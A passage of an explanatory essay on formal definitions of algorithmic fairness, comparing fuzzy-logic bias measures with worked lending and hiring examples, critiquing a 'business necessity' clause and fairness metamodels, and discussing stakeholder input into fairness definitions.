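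where ⋆ is the logic's rule for "and" and ⇒ its rule for "implies". They prove that no definition of bias that follows their axioms can give a higher value than s ⋆ e, so a system that is completely fair by this version is completely fair by all of them. The other versions add a third factor, F, which can reduce the bias, for example by ignoring small gaps.

Stakeholders can supply e directly, or one can calculate it from a base property. In the second case, two groups are indistinguishable to the degree that "the property holds for this group" and "the property holds for that group" imply each other, and e is one minus that degree. If the groups' rates are m and m′, e is the difference |m − m′| in Łukasiewicz logic and one minus the ratio of the smaller rate to the larger in Product logic. The logic therefore determines whether to subtract or divide, which is a separate decision in the four-part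 breakdown of bias measures.

Gödel logic gives a less familiar measure, one minus the lower rate. If a screening program finds 80% of tumours in one group and 79% in another, e is 0.21, although the rates differ by only one percentage point. Making the program worse for the better-off group would not reduce e unless the two rates became exactly equal, so the Gödel version mostly discourages levelling down. At exact equality, the paper's rule for "implies" makes e zero, but its summary formula still gives 0.2 for two groups at 80%, so anyone who applied the formula as printed would find discrimination between groups with identical rates.

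### One lending rule under three logics

Under rule 1 of the lending example, the bank approves 56% of group A and 38% of group B. Suppose stakeholders want to test whether this is fair to B, and set s at 0.5 because half the applicants belong to B. The table also shows the results for s = 0.9.

| | Łukasiewicz | Product | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, e | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| Bias, if s = 0.5 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.50 |
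| Fairness, if s = 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bias, if s = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Fairness, if s = 0.9 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

With s at 0.5, the same loans are completely fair in Łukasiewicz logic and completely unfair in Product and Gödel logic. The different values of e are only part of the reason. If everyone agreed that the gap was discrimination to degree 0.4, the bias would be 0 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.2 in Product logic and 0.4 in Gödel logic, and the verdict in each logic would be the same as before.

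In Product and Gödel logic, any bias makes fairness zero. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos therefore suggest that developers using these logics track bias and leave fairness to the end. In Product logic, developers can also build in a tolerance through F. Ignoring values of e below 0.2 would reproduce the four-fifths rule, and rule 1 would still fail it.

Łukasiewicz logic has a built-in tolerance, because bias is zero whenever e is at most 1 − s. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos interpret this tolerance as the truth of *not* encountering a member of the group. If s is the group's share of the population, the tolerance for a 5% minority is 95 percentage points. A bank could then approve every majority applicant and only 6% of minority applicants, and its policy would count as completely fair.

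They also allow other readings of s, such as how far society separates the group from everyone else, and suggest that s could be the same for every member of the group. But in Łukasiewicz logic, a stakeholder's answer to "How likely are you to meet someone from this group?" also fixes the answer to "How large a gap would you accept?" These are very different questions, so stakeholders should know about the link before they answer the first.

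The logic also determines how to combine results for several groups. Suppose three groups each suffer bias of 0.1. If freedom from bias is 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for each group, then freedom from bias for all three is 0.7 in Łukasiewicz logic, 0.73 in Product logic and 0.9 in Gödel logic.

Existing measures can change in the same way. ABROCA, which researchers have used to check predictions about students, averages the absolute difference between two groups' true positive rates across all false positive rates. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos derive a Product version that uses ratios instead. ABROCA treats true positive rates of 90% and 80% the same as rates of 20% and 10%, since both pairs differ by 0.10. The Product version gives 0.11 for the first pair and 0.50 for the second.

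### The sample questionnaire

An appendix to the paper illustrates one possible four-step procedure for collecting the degrees, using the example of racial discrimination in a hiring system. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos made up all the answers, so the example is not evidence of what people believe.

1. Stakeholders look at several sets of hiring results and rate the discrimination in each from 0 to 1. They don't have to say whether it is acceptable.
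2. Experts and stakeholders pick measurable quantities that seem to drive the ratings. In the example these are the absolute difference between the groups' hiring rates and one minus their ratio.
3. A small neural network learns to predict the ratings from these quantities, and stakeholders say whether its errors are acceptable.
4. Stakeholders settle what s means and which logic to use.

In the invented ratings, hiring 20% of one group and nobody from the other gets 0.4, and so does hiring 50% of one and 25% of the other. Neither the difference nor the ratio alone would treat these two cases as equal, which is why a network might be useful. But Krasanakis and Papadopoulos train the network on only five cases and check it on the same five. A real study would need many more, and they don't say how many.

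The fourth step is harder than it looks. The example uses Gödel logic because the imaginary stakeholders want to preserve "some minimum kernel of truth", but elsewhere in the paper a lasting kernel of truth is the reason to choose Product logic. A bank's customers are unlikely to choose reliably between the two logics if the people who designed the question can match one answer to both.

### The "business necessity" clause

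The example also tries out a more complicated definition. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos add a statement B, "business necessity", which echoes the employer's defence in disparate-impact cases, and require that B should never imply discrimination against members of the group. They do this by putting an extra condition into F:

not [(B and S) implies E]

They then test a system with e = 0.19 and s = 0.05. Without the new clause, its bias in Gödel logic is 0.05 and its fairness is 0. Adding the clause raises its fairness to 1. They report that this happens for any value of B above zero. They call the clause contentious and warn that people should examine such definitions critically.

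The problem arises whatever the value of B. In these logics, as in ordinary logic, anything implies a true statement. If there is discrimination, then business necessity implies it, even if the two are unrelated. The new condition therefore contradicts E, and the two can never be true together to any degree. So bias is zero in all three logics whatever the stakeholders answer, even for a company that hires every white applicant and no Black applicants.

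Consulting stakeholders would not have fixed this mistake, because experts write the part that contains it. Multiplying the bias by 1 − b, where b is the truth value of B, would at least have meant that a stronger business need excused more of the bias. Someone would still have to decide how much it should excuse, which is often the main question in a discrimination case.

### Declaring which attributes matter

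Another approach is to ask people which attributes should matter and build a measure from their answers. Mendez and Kampik (2025), in *Specification, Application, and Operationalization of a Metamodel of Fairness*, do this with a metamodel, a general template for describing fairness problems. A user lists the people concerned, the resources they might receive and the attributes of each, then says which attributes are relevant to the decision and which are irrelevant. Group fairness then requires similar outcomes for people with and without an irrelevant attribute, and individual fairness requires the same outcome for people who share a relevant one.

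Their main example has six loan applicants. Applicants 4, 5 and 6 have a protected attribute that should be irrelevant. Applicants 2, 3, 5 and 6 have another attribute that is essential for a loan. The first row of the table is their own example of group fairness, and the other two rows apply their formulas to different decisions.

| Loans go to applicants | Group fairness | Individual fairness |
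|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 5 and 6 | Yes, two thirds of each group | No |
| 2, 3, 5 and 6 | Yes, two thirds of each group | Yes |
| 1 and 4 | Yes, one third of each group | Yes |

The second decision is the sensible one, because it gives loans to exactly the people who have the essential attribute. But the third also passes both tests, and it gives loans only to people who lack the attribute. The formula for individual fairness requires people with the same attribute to get the same decision, but it doesn't require the decision to favor people who have it. Producing a good measure therefore requires knowing both which attributes are relevant and whether each should count for or against a person.

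In the 2026 version, Mendez and Kampik extend group fairness from the share of people who receive something to the average value they get from it, and they allow a weighted average of several measures. With equal weights, the first decision in the table scores 0.5, because it passes one test and fails the other. Joining the two tests with "and" would give 0 in any of the three fuzzy logics. Choosing a weighted average over "and" is a moral choice, because it lets success by one standard make up for failure by another.

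Group fairness does not always prevent envy between people who differ only in a protected attribute, although the 2026 paper offers a proof that it does. In the first decision in the table, group fairness holds and applicants 3 and 5 differ only in that attribute, yet 5 gets a loan and 3 does not.

Both versions come with Tiles, a set of software blocks that users can connect to calculate a measure. Mendez and Kampik prove, for example, that one arrangement of blocks correctly tests whether everyone receives the same amount. Such a proof shows that the program matches the definition, but the definition may still be wrong. Their COMPAS example uses the strength of the correlation between false positives and the protected attribute as its measure. Because a score of 1 means perfectly fair in their framework, the most biased predictions get the best score. They acknowledge that writing measures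 is error-prone, and they have so far used the framework mainly on toy examples.

d'Aloisio, Di Sipio and colleagues (2024), in *How Fair Are We?*, take a more practical route with a tool called MODNESS. Users name the sensitive attribute, the groups, the favourable outcome and the measure, and the tool generates code to run the test. The groups need not be people. In one case the tool checks whether a program that recommends software libraries to developers favours popular libraries over lesser-known ones that would suit the task better.

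The participants in their workflow are an expert in the field, a legal expert and a data scientist. For university admissions, the expert in the field is the person who manages admissions. Applicants have no role, so the tool gives users more freedom to define fairness without giving the people affected any more say.

### What axioms can settle

Writing a definition as axioms separates choices that a single number would hide, and it lets other people find mistakes such as the one in the business necessity clause. It can also show what follows from a choice, such as the link between Łukasiewicz logic and a tolerance of 1 − s.

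But the axioms don't determine which base property to compare. Rule 1 has unequal approval rates but equal error rates. With true positive rates as the base property, e is zero in Product and Łukasiewicz logic, so the rule is completely fair to B whatever value stakeholders give s. Cleary and Cole, or Northpointe and ProPublica, could have accepted the same axioms and still disagreed.

The axioms also do not remove the conflicts between criteria. If stakeholders want two criteria that the impossibility theorems show cannot hold together, some gap between groups will remain, so the combined fairness is zero in Product and Gödel logic unless someone adds a tolerance. Łukasiewicz logic can give a value above zero, but only because it has a tolerance built in.

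The choice of logic may also be left to whoever builds the system. Greco, Alberici and colleagues (2023), in *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks*, trained a neural network to satisfy equal selection rates written as a fuzzy axiom. On the Adult income data, the gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 20 percentage points to about 1, and accuracy rose from 80.5% to 82.3%. They used Gödel's rule for "implies" and the Product rule for "and" because these worked best in training, which is a good engineering reason but unrelated to anyone's beliefs about discrimination. A stakeholder who read only the axiom wouldn't know about this choice.

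### What stakeholders can settle

Stakeholders know better what a gap means in their own setting and which gaps they care about. Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas (2025), in *Negotiating AI fairness*, tried part of this with participants including migrants, unemployed people and women at risk of social exclusion. Computer scientists split fairness measures into blocks, and social scientists helped turn the blocks into non-mathematical questions. Participants then ranked four properties that might be equal across groups: selection rates, true positive rates, true negative rates and accuracy.

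For financial decisions, the stakeholders ranked true positive rates significantly above the other measures. For identity checks, they gave similar importance to true positive rates, true negative rates and accuracy. Equal selection rates mattered less to them in both settings. These rankings help choose a base property, which the axioms leave open, but they don't supply the degrees of discrimination that the fuzzy definition needs. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos expect such numbers to be harder to collect than opinions in words.

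Some of the participants' concerns do not fit into the definition because they are not judgments about how discriminatory a gap is. Participants wanted a human to make the final decision and wanted room for personal circumstances. One expert whom Gibin and colleagues interviewed had seen a similar split in workshops on finance, where lenders wanted AI to be systematic and bank clients wanted it to be compassionate.

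Even when everyone rates the same gap, they may disagree, and someone has to merge their answers. Suppose applicants rate a gap at 0.8 and the bank's managers rate it at 0.2. In Łukasiewicz logic with s at 0.7, three simple ways of merging the ratings give three results:

| Rating used | e | Bias | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| The average | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The higher | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

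Krasanakis and Papadopoulos note that logicians have studied how to merge beliefs in this family of logics, but that nobody had applied the results to definitions of fairness. A merging rule can be consistent and still favour one side. Using the lower rating lets the managers overrule the applicants, while averaging over individuals favours whichever side has more people.

The result also depends on whose ratings are included. When Gibin and colleagues asked people how they felt about AI making decisions, one answered: "I feel OK, because I am an educated white young male." A migrant in the workshops objected that AI would rate them lower than an otherwise identical person. Averaging their ratings would produce a moderate score that reflects neither view, and it would give equal weight to someone who expects to lose from the system and someone who does not. Gibin and colleagues think such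 differences call for negotiation, but they warn that negotiation tends to favour whoever already has more power. In a bank, the more powerful side usually also chooses the logic and the rule for merging.
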